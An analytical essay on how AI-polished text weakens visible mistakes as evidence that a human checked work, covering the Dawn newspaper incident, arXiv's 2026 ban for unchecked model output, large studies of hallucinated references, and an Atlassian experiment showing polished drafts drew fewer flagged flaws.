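# Visible mistakes as a sign that no human checked the work, and what could replace them

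## What a visible mistake tells a reader about checking

A visible error is a mistake that a reader can notice without checking the substance of a piece of work, such as a typo, a heading with nothing under it, or a leftover drafting note. Readers have long taken such errors as evidence that nobody checked the work, and editors, teachers and managers have used that inference to decide what to read closely and what to send back. Checking here means that a person compares the content with sources, data, tests or their own knowledge before passing it on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this inference less useful because they produce correct grammar, tidy formatting and professional wording whether or not anyone checks the content.

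On 12 November 2025 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed a business report headed "Auto sales rev up in October". Its last paragraph began "If you want, I can also create an even snappier 'front-page style' version" and went on to offer punchy statistics and a bold layout. This was a chatbot's offer of further work, which somebody had copied onto the page along with the article. Journalists mostly called it a prompt, but a prompt is what a person types in. The American television station KGTV looked into the incident and confirmed it in *Fact or Fiction*.

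Storyboard18's *Pakistani daily Dawn faces backlash ChatGPT prompt appears in newspaper report* says that readers on social media saw a lapse in editorial oversight. They presumably reasoned that anyone who read the last paragraph would have deleted it, so probably nobody read it, and probably nobody checked the car sales figures against the industry's data either. The inference about the figures is the weakest step. In *Regret* (2025), a notice published the next day, Dawn's editor acknowledged that the paper had used AI to edit the report, against its own policy, and that "AI-generated artefact text" had reached print. If AI was first used at the editing stage, a journalist may well have checked the figures before that and lost control of the text afterwards. The notice does not correct the figures.

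Such a mistake can also remain in a text that someone reads, because reading is evidently less thorough than checking. In July 2026, Spider's Web's *Polityk miał wygłosić ważne przemówienie. Odczytał instrukcję od chatbota* (2026) reported that a Canadian politician had read a chatbot's instruction aloud in a speech.

### Three questions that people confuse

A reader of the Dawn report might want to know whether a model wrote it, whether a human checked it, or whether it is correct. Any combination of answers is possible. An analyst can check a model's draft line by line and find it correct, and a person can type a whole report, check nothing, and still be right by luck. The leftover remark is near-conclusive evidence that a model handled the text and fairly strong evidence that no one checked the final version, but it is rather weak evidence about whether the figures for October's car sales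 are correct.

A case from Wyoming shows that a mistake can indicate how a story was written but not whether its quotations are real. According to Fortune (2024), CJ Baker, a reporter at the Powell Tribune, first felt that some quotations from the state's governor and a local prosecutor in a competing paper, the Cody Enterprise, were slightly off. Then some of the phrasing struck him as robotic. The giveaway was the ending of an article about the comedian Larry the Cable Guy, whom a local parade had chosen as its grand marshal. Baker could infer from that ending that AI had helped write the stories, but someone still had to ask whether the governor had said the words attributed to him.

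Work that looks correct can also contain mistakes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, described a publication by one of the world's largest accounting firms and relayed a warning from the detection company GPTZero that hallucinated citations are on the rise. A hallucinated citation is one that a language model produces to a work that does not exist. It has an author, a year and a plausible title, and it looks like the citations around it until someone tries to find the work. It is therefore a hidden error, a mistake that a person finds only by checking the substance.

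Rules and surveys often address one of the three questions while seeming to address another. Dawn's AI policy promises readers an editor's note whenever AI substantially helped with an article. This note is an authorship signal, meaning that it indicates who or what wrote the work. A reader who sees it still does not know whether anyone compared the article with the data. That reader lacks a review signal, which is anything an observer can see that is more likely when a human has checked the work than when no one has.

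Research on "workslop", a recent word for AI-made work that looks finished but is of little use, combines all three. In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins examined the wording of the survey behind the best-known estimates, which 1,150 full-time employees in the United States answered. The first substantive question was about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, was low in quality "and/or" seemed to show too little effort by the sender. Someone who answered yes may have received a careless memo that a colleague typed by hand, or a careful one that sounded machine-written. Later analysis can't separate these cases from careless AI-made work, so the survey's figures for frequency and cost cover all of them.

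Most readers ultimately care about correctness, but it takes the most work of the three to establish, so they usually rely on evidence of checking instead. The preprint repository arXiv used the same criterion when it introduced a one-year ban for unchecked model output.

### One thousand reports

How much a visible error reveals about checking depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such errors appear in unchecked work than in checked work. Suppose a manager receives 1,000 reports. Colleagues have checked 600 of them, nobody has checked the other 400, and the manager cannot tell which are which. Before looking at any report, the manager should think it 40% likely to be unchecked. This 40% is the base rate.

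Now suppose visible errors appear in 5% of the 600 checked reports and 50% of the 400 unchecked ones. That gives 30 checked and 200 unchecked reports with an error, so a report with an error is 87% likely to be unchecked (200 of 230). The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is 50% divided by 5%, or 10, so an error multiplies the odds of "unchecked" by 10, from 400:600 to 4,000:600. A clean report is 26% likely to be unchecked (200 of 770), down from 40% for all reports.

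Now suppose everyone starts running their drafts through a language model, and visible errors become 25 times rarer in both groups. They would then appear in 0.2% of checked reports and 2% of unchecked ones.

| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Checked reports with a visible error | 30 of 600 | 1.2 of 600 |
| Unchecked reports with a visible error | 200 of 400 | 8 of 400 |
| Likelihood ratio of an error | 10 | 10 |
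| Chance that a report with an error is unchecked | 87% | 87% |
| Chance that a clean report is unchecked | 26% | about 40% |

A manager who finds an error has as much reason as before to suspect that nobody checked the report. The ratio is still 10, so the probability is still 87%. But errors now appear in only 8 unchecked reports, down from 200, and the other 392 look clean. A clean report is about 40% likely to be unchecked, which is the base rate, so seeing clean prose tells the manager almost nothing.

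This result assumes that errors fell by the same factor in both groups, which they may not have. If people who check their work also retype parts of it by hand, they will put a few typos back. Suppose 1% of checked reports then contain an error and only 0.2% of unchecked ones do. A typo would now be evidence that someone had checked the report, and would lower the manager's estimate that it was unchecked from 40% to 12%. Some writers already leave typos in on purpose to look human. A chatbot's leftover remark is much stronger evidence that nobody checked, since it rarely survives even a casual reading by the person responsible. If such remarks were 200 times more common in unchecked work than in checked work, finding one would raise the manager's estimate from 40% to above 99%. Visible errors therefore vary widely in how strongly they indicate unchecked work, and the strongest kind appears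 only when a model has worked on the text.

The base rate of unchecked reports may also change. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School cites an MIT experiment in which the vast majority of participants did not bother to edit what ChatGPT gave them (Mollick 2024, a book excerpt in *AI's ability to write for us*). A person can leave a text unedited after checking it against the sources and finding nothing to change. Still, if the convenience of the tool raised the number of unchecked reports from 400 to 600, a clean report in the second column would be about 60% likely to be unchecked.

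### Why clean prose used to count

Nobody designed typos to tell readers that work was unchecked, whereas an audit is signed so that others can rely on it. People make typos because they type badly and in a hurry. Typos happened to go along with a lack of checking because a person who goes back over the figures also rereads the sentences that contain them. Since the link was accidental, nobody was responsible for maintaining it or announcing that it was failing.

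Visible mistakes were also an unfair signal, in ways that a designed one might have avoided. People who write in a second language make visible errors even in work they have checked carefully. If 25% of their checked reports contain an error and 50% of their unchecked reports do, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a manager who still reads every typo as carelessness will be wrong about 43% of the time.

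Readers could use visible mistakes to reject work, but they could not use the absence of mistakes to confirm that someone had checked it. Even in the first column of the table, where errors were common, no one had checked a quarter of the clean reports. Programmers make the same distinction with "code smells", surface features of a program that suggest deeper trouble. A reviewer who notices one looks harder at that part of the code, but doesn't take the absence of smells as proof that the program works. Readers go wrong when they reverse the rule and treat polish as a stand-in for correctness or care, a habit that can be called "surface proxy".

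Yet the habit was not foolish, as the idea of a costly signal explains. A costly signal is believable because it takes much more effort to give falsely than truthfully. Imagine two people who each want to hand in a clean report. The first has checked every figure and caught most of the typos along the way, so ten more minutes will finish the job. The second has checked nothing and would need an hour of proofreading to make the report look as clean, and people who skip the checking tend not to have that hour. This fifty-minute difference made cleanness informative. With a language model, either of them can clean up the report in a few seconds, which removes the difference.

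Mollick's example is the letter of recommendation. A good one takes a professor a long time to write, and that time is part of the message because few professors would spend it on a student they did not support. "We are setting our time on fire", he writes, to show others that the letter deserves reading. A model can now write a better letter than most of those he receives without taking up the professor's time, so a good letter is no longer evidence of the professor's interest. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, makes the same argument about cover letters, since strong ones used to come only from candidates who thought the job was right for them. It proposes letters of recommendation as the remedy. That is compatible with Mollick's argument only if a recommendation's value now lies in who is willing to sign it and not at all in how well it is written.

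Mollick had stated the general thesis in January 2024, in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He observed that in many organisations, people's measurable output is words. Their colleagues treat the number of words as a sign of effort and their quality as a sign of intelligence, while "the degree to which the words are error-free is an indicator of care." His example is a middle manager's weekly report on a large project. Its contents may hardly matter. The senior manager glances at it, sees that it is substantial and well written, and concludes that the middle manager has been talking to the right people and keeping an eye on the project. Anyone with an AI assistant in their word processor can now produce that report without talking to anybody.

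To show how little effort such documents had come to require, Mollick started five AI tools at once. In 59 seconds he had drafts of a slide deck, a syllabus, a market research summary, a product launch and kitchen designs. He noted that errors remained but were "increasingly subtle and rare". This was one user's impression of early 2024 models, and he didn't measure the errors. If he was right, though, the mistakes readers could see were the first to disappear.

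Two years later, *Simulacrum of Knowledge Work* (2026) made a stronger version of the argument. It starts from the same observation, that people judged reports and analyses by proxies such as typos and obvious slips because judging the substance was slow. Language models reproduce the proxies without the work behind them, so the reader can no longer tell whether the output is good without redoing the work. The essay concludes that a great deal of money has gone into systems that people use to imitate work. In *Most intellectual labour is proof of work*, jsbarretto (2026) goes further, arguing that the purpose of most documents has very little to do with their contents. They exist as evidence that the author took the time to think, which is needed because the managers who must judge an expert's work are not experts themselves. This is overstated, since someone does eventually need the information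 in financial records and contract bids. But the point about managers is a good one, and it explains why losing a crude cue could matter even in organisations full of intelligent people.

Some readers of *Simulacrum of Knowledge Work* immediately objected that much polished human work was always poor. One, a consultant with ten years of corporate clients, had seen plenty of reports that were well formatted, factually accurate and worthless as thinking. On this view, polish was never a reliable sign of quality, and anyone who accepted work because it looked good was never evaluating it. The objection is correct but limited, and the table already allows for it, since 200 of the 770 clean reports in the first column were unchecked.

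The essay's author replied with a narrower claim, that evaluating knowledge work now takes more effort because the easy measures no longer track quality well, though someone who always judged the substance directly may notice little change apart from having more to read. This claim survives the objection, and the example can be used to quantify it. A manager who wanted to find 200 unchecked reports once had to open the 230 with visible errors. Now that such errors are rare, only about nine reports contain one, and 8 of those are unchecked. The manager must open about 485 clean reports to find the other 192. This roughly doubles the work, and the reader has to do it. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues described the same shift in the Harvard Business Review, writing of workslop that "it transfers the effort from creator to receiver", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced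 without comment on his weblog (Willison 2025).

A reader can verify a sales figure only by going back to its source, because a wrong figure looks the same as a right one. Some readers replied that the extra labour is small, because verifying an answer is usually easier than finding one. Their argument holds for a Sudoku, where the finished grid contains everything a checker needs, but not for a sales figure.

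*My polish costs nothing* (2026), by the forum user post_below, draws the most sweeping conclusion, that when a model is fluent by default, "the fluency carries no information". Its title comes from a remark a Claude model made about itself. The second column of the table shows almost the same thing about checking. One reply correctly pointed out that AI has been a real help to colleagues who speak English as a second language. Their polish doesn't show whether they checked their work either, but at least their typos no longer count against them.

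### Four tests for a replacement

If polish can no longer do the job, something else might, and the history of the old cue suggests what to require of it.

A replacement should be harder to give when no one has checked the work. This is the costly-signal condition. In the example, the sign must appear much more often in the 600 checked reports than in the 400 unchecked ones. A label disclosing the use of AI doesn't meet this condition, because a writer can attach it to an unchecked report as easily as to a checked one.

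A replacement signal should be quick to verify. Busy people relied on typos because they could spot one in a second. If a manager can confirm the new signal only by repeating the whole analysis, it saves the manager no work.

Whatever replaces visible mistakes as a sign of checking should concern the substance of the work. Clean spelling suggested accurate figures only because the same person's careful habits produced both, and it stopped doing so once a tool took over the spelling. Evidence about the figures themselves doesn't depend on who or what did the spelling.

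Finally, a replacement should still work once people know about it. This is the problem described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which *Simulacrum of Knowledge Work* mentions by name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Typos worked partly because few writers thought of them as a test. A replacement will have to work on writers who know it is a test and have a language model to help them pass.

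A practice that Willison recommends to programmers shows how the four requirements conflict. He says that before asking a colleague to review code, a programmer should run it by hand, see it do the right thing, and where possible paste the commands and their output into the review. This evidence concerns substance, and a colleague can verify it in a minute by running the same commands. But it is only somewhat harder to produce without testing the code, since a model can write convincing output for a program that nobody has run. Once this is common knowledge, the pasted output is useful as evidence only if reviewers occasionally run the commands.

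## arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked model output

arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, papers that have not yet gone through peer review. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who leave certain telltale mistakes in a submission. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model generated, he wrote in a thread that 404 Media quoted, "we can't trust anything in the paper." arXiv thus made the old informal inference official, in what The Next Web called the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for careless AI-generated papers.

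### What counts as evidence

Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references and "meta-comments", which are remarks that a model adds to the requested text and nobody deletes. One meta-comment was an offer to make changes to a 200-word summary. Another was a note that the data in a table were illustrative and that the authors should fill in the real numbers from their experiments.

A leftover offer is a visible error, like the one that Dawn printed. A hallucinated reference is hidden, but anyone can expose it with a one-minute search, even without knowing the field. arXiv thus extended the old cue from mistakes a reader can see to mistakes a reader can quickly look up. The note about illustrative data is the most damaging example because it suggests that the results are invented. It gives a moderator reason to distrust the table without guessing at the authors' habits.

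The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. Ars Technica (2026) described the peer-review requirement as permanent. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). An author can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases." Three peer-reviewed papers typically end the restriction.

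arXiv's Code of Conduct makes each author responsible for all of a paper's contents, however they were produced, as Dietterich noted in a post that Research Information reproduced. Sigurðsson said that a detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses. Authors can appeal. Sigurðsson described these measures as enforcement of existing policy, and Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been punishing violations but had lacked standard penalties for misuse of AI.

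### 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate of how many such references exist. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, is a co-author. The study covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities) and a sample from PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

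A program extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two large databases of scholarly work. It found 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had titles that the program had misread. The team used a language model to remove the non-academic works and reread the misread titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

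Some real works still had no match, because databases have gaps and authors format references oddly. The unmatched share had been fairly steady before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took that level as the normal rate of human error and database gaps, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024. Their data end in August 2025. Assuming that the trend held until December, they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

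| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Nearly two thirds of August's total came from PubMed Central, whose articles have already passed peer review, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) described the references as appearing in preprints.

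The evidence linking hallucinated references to language models is circumstantial but reasonably strong. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of hallucinated references rises with the estimated use of models in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and papers whose abstracts sound more machine-written contain more of these references. The total is probably too low, since the team checked only titles and so accepted references that had a real title but invented authors. The method gives a rate for a whole collection but can't identify which references are fake. To act on a particular paper, arXiv needs proof about that paper, which its moderators still have to find themselves.

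### Does one fake reference discredit a paper?

Dietterich infers from a hallucinated reference that the authors did not check the model's output, and concludes from this that the rest of the paper is unreliable. If authors miss such simple things, he asked in his interview with Nature, "what else are they not checking for?"

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for his view. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these papers for other reasons, and fake references do seem to occur alongside other faults. But moderators reject papers for many reasons besides false results, so the comparison can't show how often the findings of an affected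 paper are wrong.

The same study also raises the main difficulty for the inference. Zhao and colleagues found that a small number of badly contaminated papers did not account for the rise. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match grew by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth had no match grew by 3.6 points. Most affected papers have one or a few fake references in a list of real ones.

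Suppose two teams each submit a paper with fifty references, and a chatbot invents one in five of the references it suggests, which is about the lowest rate in the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. The first team has read 45 of its sources and adds five from the chatbot without checking them, so one is likely to be fake. The second team takes all fifty from the chatbot, looks them up, and catches nine of the ten fakes. Each list then contains one hallucinated reference. arXiv could suspend both teams, although its stated reason fits only the first, which didn't check. The second team's paper is probably worse, because the first team knows its field and the second may have read none of its sources.

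Much of the disagreement is about whether authors who are careless about one part of their work are careless about the rest. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who investigates research misconduct, thinks they are. He asks how anyone can trust authors to scrutinise their data if they can't be bothered to check their references (Grove, 2026, *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*). *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, takes a similar view. It argues that authors who don't allow time to check a model's citations either misunderstand the errors that models make or don't make accuracy a priority. Machine learning researchers can hardly claim to misunderstand those errors. The argument is fair for authors who never checked, though it overlooks those who checked and missed an error.

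Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a fake reference to driving slightly over the speed limit. Another economist, Eric Rasmusen, argued that good researchers shouldn't waste their talent on getting the page numbers of references right. A wrong page number is a poor comparison to a fake reference, since it still leads a reader to a real source. But Rasmusen and Miller are right that a person can be careless about a bibliography and careful about a proof, especially if a co-author compiled the bibliography.

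The inference is therefore stronger when one person did everything, which is common among the affected papers. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucination rates fall sharply as teams grow, and that senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% less than those on comparable papers. About a third had published nothing before. A fake reference in a lone author's first paper is a serious warning about the whole paper, while in a paper with twelve authors it mainly reflects on whoever compiled the reference list.

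The number of fake references matters too. The librarian Aaron Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Few people would defend the rest of the text. The British Educational Research Association, which removed 19 papers with suspected hallucinated references, told Grove that such references call for further scrutiny, particularly when there are many, and that editors then decide. Programmers treat a code smell the same way, and this approach fits the evidence better than Dietterich's "anything in the paper", but it requires editors who have time to investigate. According to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators for about 1,000 papers a day. They need a reason to stop reading a paper, and one fake reference is a good reason to do that but a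 weaker reason to ban every author for a year.

### What reviewers did not look up

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. Rejected papers contain them at a much higher rate, but arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects. The moderators are hardly to blame, since their job is to keep out unsuitable papers, not to verify citations.

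Journals promise more checking, but most hallucinated references got through that too. The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Editors, reviewers, copy-editors and the authors had together removed about one in seven. The figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so reviewers may have stopped other affected papers. The tenth of journals with the highest impact had noticeably fewer hallucinated references and the lowest tenth noticeably more, but there was no clear trend in between.

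Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading artificial intelligence conference, overlooked hallucinated references in 53 papers accepted in 2025, though three to five experts had reviewed each one. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 hallucinated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies these references. Forty-nine of the 53 papers contained only one or two, which agrees with the pattern in Zhao's data, and one paper contained 13.

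Two of the 100 were visible errors. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and said that a link was still to come. A reviewer could notice that without a database, so the reviewers of that paper most likely did not read its reference list, though they may have read the proofs and experiments closely. About a third of the fakes had a working link or identifier that led to a different, real paper, and a reviewer who clicked on it and saw a paper might well have been satisfied.

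*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises a separate audit of PubMed Central by Topaz and colleagues, published in The Lancet. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of roughly 2.5 million articles. The share of articles with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Affected articles thus became roughly ten times as common among the articles journals published, while the number of authors relying on chatbots presumably grew. We can't tell from the audit how many others the reviewers caught, because it contains no rejected manuscripts.

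The two studies agree about the trend but differ widely on the number. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025, about twice what the Lancet audit found in over three years. Topaz and colleagues could verify only references with a standard identifier, which an invented reference may well lack, and they checked suspicious cases by hand. Zhao and colleagues counted every unexplained rise in unmatched titles as hallucinated references. The true number could be anywhere in a wide range.

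### Bans, appeals and co-authors

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce its rule. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts a year will contain hallucinated references, that staff must judge each case and answer each appeal, and that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv punishes only a few. The number may be higher than he suggests. If affected arXiv papers averaged 1.9 fake references each, as they did at NeurIPS, the 3,353 fake references on arXiv in August 2025 would mean nearly 1,800 affected papers that month.

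Software can't yet make these decisions. Badalova and Mayr tried five reference checkers on 104 references, of which 71 were real and 33 were fake or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the real ones. The checker with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 real references and missed 15 faulty ones. The test was small, but false alarms matter a great deal when fakes are rare. At Zhao's rate, about four in 1,000 arXiv references are hallucinated. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would flag those four and about 500 real ones.

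Human checkers also have difficulty judging references. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked references in computing education by hand. Of 828 references in which the listed authors seemed not to match the cited paper, 229 were correct in the published PDF, and the mistake was in the publisher's database. Other cases are ambiguous. A Nature feature (2026) describes a citation that a researcher named Cabanac found to his own work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named the wrong journal and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. He suspected that a chatbot had produced it, which is possible, but a moderator would have to decide whether a garbled reference to a real preprint is "incontrovertible" evidence.

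arXiv's main answer is deterrence. Dietterich told Nature that it was publicising the sanctions to discourage the behaviour. Whether this works is hard to judge, because arXiv does not appear to have published the number of suspensions. 澎湃新闻 reported only that it banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references.

In October arXiv introduced a cap that requires no evidence about checking. Each submitter is limited to two papers a month and three active submissions, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, reports that arXiv introduced it because of 40,363 submissions in September, twice the number of two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. She objects that the pace of science now depends on volunteers' free time. Sigurðsson conceded that the cap also delays sound papers, and nearly 4,000 were waiting for release that month.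 The cap hasn't reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives a record 42,152 for October. Careless and careful authors face the same limit, so the cap rations moderators' time but doesn't help readers judge whether someone checked a given paper.

The other common objection, reported by ScienceAlert, is that specialists on a large paper each work on their own part and trust their co-authors with the rest, so it seems harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of people for one member's fake reference. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that co-authors share responsibility only if they agreed to be listed, and that adding people without their knowledge is itself misconduct. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration find and punish whoever posted the paper, though arXiv might also suspend that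 person.

He mentioned no such exception for a paper with ten or twenty authors. But the objection is weaker for made-up references than for most other errors. A statistician who can't check a colleague's chemistry can still find out in a minute whether a cited chemistry paper exists. Joint responsibility gives every co-author a reason to check.

Another complaint is that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, whose company Reviewer3 sells AI-assisted peer review, made this point to Nature. Dietterich replied that irresponsible work elsewhere doesn't justify allowing it on arXiv. That reply defends the ban as a way to protect arXiv, but doesn't show that the ban would reduce the total number of unchecked papers.

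### Why fake references may become rare

Miller predicted in June 2026 that hallucinated references would disappear within a few years, or even months. The design of some academic search tools makes his prediction plausible. An ordinary chatbot without a search tool composes a reference from patterns in its training data. Tay explains that tools such as Consensus and Undermind instead search a database for relevant papers and label each result. A language model then drafts an answer that cites those labels. Ordinary code checks every label in the draft against the list of retrieved papers, makes the model try again if one does not match, and then adds the full references. Because the model never writes a reference itself, it has little opportunity to invent one.

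Tay checked 100 references from the two tools. A verification service confidently matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty database entries. He calls this a small, informal probe. He also cites two earlier studies of similar tools, which likewise found practically no invented references.

The ban will probably speed up the change. Authors who know about it can run a reference checker before submitting and delete whatever it flags, without opening any of the sources. Their papers will then pass arXiv's test, and a clean reference list will be weaker evidence that a human checked the work. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's quality-control tools have a "short useful lifetime" because users react to them while AI tools keep improving.

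None of this had shown up in the figures by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off, and the rate in the Lancet audit was highest in its final weeks. Denny and colleagues confirmed 17 hallucinated references at the main American computing education conference in 2026, up from three the year before. These figures all predate the ban.

Fake references may also become harder to recognise as they spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Their procedure accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. An invented reference will pass such a check once enough authors copy it, and some of those authors may have taken it from a published bibliography without using a chatbot. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fakes to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it.

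If authors switch to tools that retrieve real papers, the most likely remaining fault is a real source that does not support the sentence citing it. Miller considers this much worse than a fake reference, because readers who look up the source will find it and may not check what it says. This fault is also poor evidence that a model was involved, since an earlier study that Denny and colleagues cite had already found computing education researchers misrepresenting the papers they cited. A moderator who suspects it has to read both the submission and the source, and the authors can always reply that they understood the source differently.

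## Experiments on polish and missed flaws

Polish doesn't help a reader find hidden errors such as a misrepresented source, and it may do harm if it makes people less willing or less able to look for faults. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about research done with AI agents, argues that polished manuscripts force reviewers to work harder, but it offers no data, and reviewers might just as easily check less carefully.

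In 2026 Atlassian, the software company that makes the project tracker Jira, ran an experiment on this question. Its Teamwork Lab recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and kept 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three versions of a proposal for reducing IT help desk requests. The first version was unpolished. The second had "AI polish", which Atlassian defines as correct grammar, added formatting and business language in place of plain words. The third had the same polish, plus the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

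The researchers had built two flaws into the proposal. It described a self-help site for employees but no way of getting them to visit it, and it measured success by site traffic when the aim was to reduce help-desk requests. Neither flaw is a typo or even a false statement, so the experiment tests checking rather than proofreading. To catch the flaws, a reader has to ask what the plan is for and notice that something is missing.

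Readers of the polished version flagged both flaws less often and were less willing to give feedback, although they spent much longer on the document. They also had a higher opinion of its author.

| | Unpolished | AI-polished | AI-polished, "Early Draft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the missing adoption plan | baseline | 22% less likely | no figure |
| Flagged the wrong measure of success | baseline | 15% less likely | no figure |
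| Time spent reviewing | baseline | 62% more | no figure |
| Willingness to give feedback | baseline | 18% lower | back to baseline |
| Rated the draft as highly finalised | about 15% | 37% | 21% |
| Agreed that the author put in high effort | about 38% | 64% | 69% |

Atlassian reports that polish made readers 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised and 1.7 times as likely to see high effort. The two approximate figures, for the unpolished version, come from dividing 37% by 2.5 and 64% by 1.7.

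That calculation can't be done for the flaws, because Atlassian doesn't give the share of readers who caught them and doesn't appear to have published a fuller report. "22% less likely" is probably a relative figure. If half the readers of the unpolished draft noticed the missing adoption plan, a relative drop of 22% would mean that 39% of the polished draft's readers did, while a drop of 22 percentage points would mean that 28% did.

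How far to trust the result also depends on the unreported shares of readers who caught the flaw. Suppose the 15% fall is relative and about 300 people read each version. If 80% of the first group caught the wrong measure of success, the fall would leave 68%, and chance would rarely produce such a gap. If 50% caught it, the fall would leave 42.5%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. If only 20% caught it, the fall would leave 17%, and chance could easily explain the gap. Atlassian calls the drop in flaw detection significant, so the shares were presumably not that low, but readers can't check this. The company also studied only one document, and it sells software for writing and sharing documents.

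### More time, fewer objections

Haste can't be the whole explanation. If polish had simply encouraged people to skim, they would have finished sooner, and they took 62% longer.

Readers may have spent part of the extra time on extra text. Atlassian says that people read the polished version 31% more slowly. Reading time is length divided by speed, so if the two figures compare the same groups, the polished text was 1.62 × 0.69 = 1.12 times as long as the unpolished one. If so, the researchers changed the proposal's length as well as its style. An extra 12% of text makes a flaw slightly easier to miss, and length can impress readers by itself. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* cites a finding that scoring models using only the word count and its square can explain 53% of the variance in human ratings of essays. Some of this relationship must reflect quality, since a student with more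 to say writes more.

Still, most of the additional time came from slower reading, which Atlassian's own hypothesis doesn't predict. Its researchers suspected that readers take rough edges as a sign that a draft needs careful review, and become less careful when it is polished. Less careful readers ought to read faster. The slow reading suggests that the business language may have been hard to understand. Someone who is busy decoding a sentence about stakeholder enablement has less attention left for the question of whether anyone will visit the site. If jargon is the cause, a human consultant could do the same damage without AI, and an AI edit into plain English might do none.

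Another possibility is that readers noticed the flaws and kept quiet. A language model coded the participants' open-ended answers, so a flaw presumably counted as detected only if the participant wrote about it. Readers of the polished version were 18% less willing to give feedback, a drop about as large as the fall in detection. Perhaps they thought it rude or pointless to criticise a document that looked finished. In either case, the proposal's author doesn't learn about the flaws. But inviting criticism should help if readers are holding back, and there is no reason to expect it to help if they saw nothing wrong.

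### What the "Early Draft" label changed

The third group could have helped to separate these explanations, because it read the same polished text. If its members had caught the flaws as often as readers of the unpolished draft, the wording could hardly have been the obstacle. Atlassian says that the label and the request for feedback "almost entirely" negate the effect of polish, but its supporting figures cover only willingness to criticise, perceived finality and perceived effort. It gives no figures for flaw detection, so the label may have produced better criticism or only more of it.

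The results also don't show how much of the change was due to the label. People who have just been explicitly asked for feedback will be more willing to give it, with or without a label. A fourth group with the request and no label would have settled this. The drop in perceived finality, about 16 of the 22 points that polish had added, is easier to credit to the label, since the label marked the draft as early. Atlassian also suggests that the label increases perceived effort, but with groups of this size the difference between 64% and 69% could easily be chance.

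The "Early Draft" label is useful for colleagues who want criticism. It indicates how finished a draft is, not whether anyone has checked it, so it isn't a review signal. If it works, it does so by prompting readers to do the checking, which limits it to documents that really are early. Dawn could not have printed "Early Draft" above its report on car sales, and an accounting firm can't put it on a published study.

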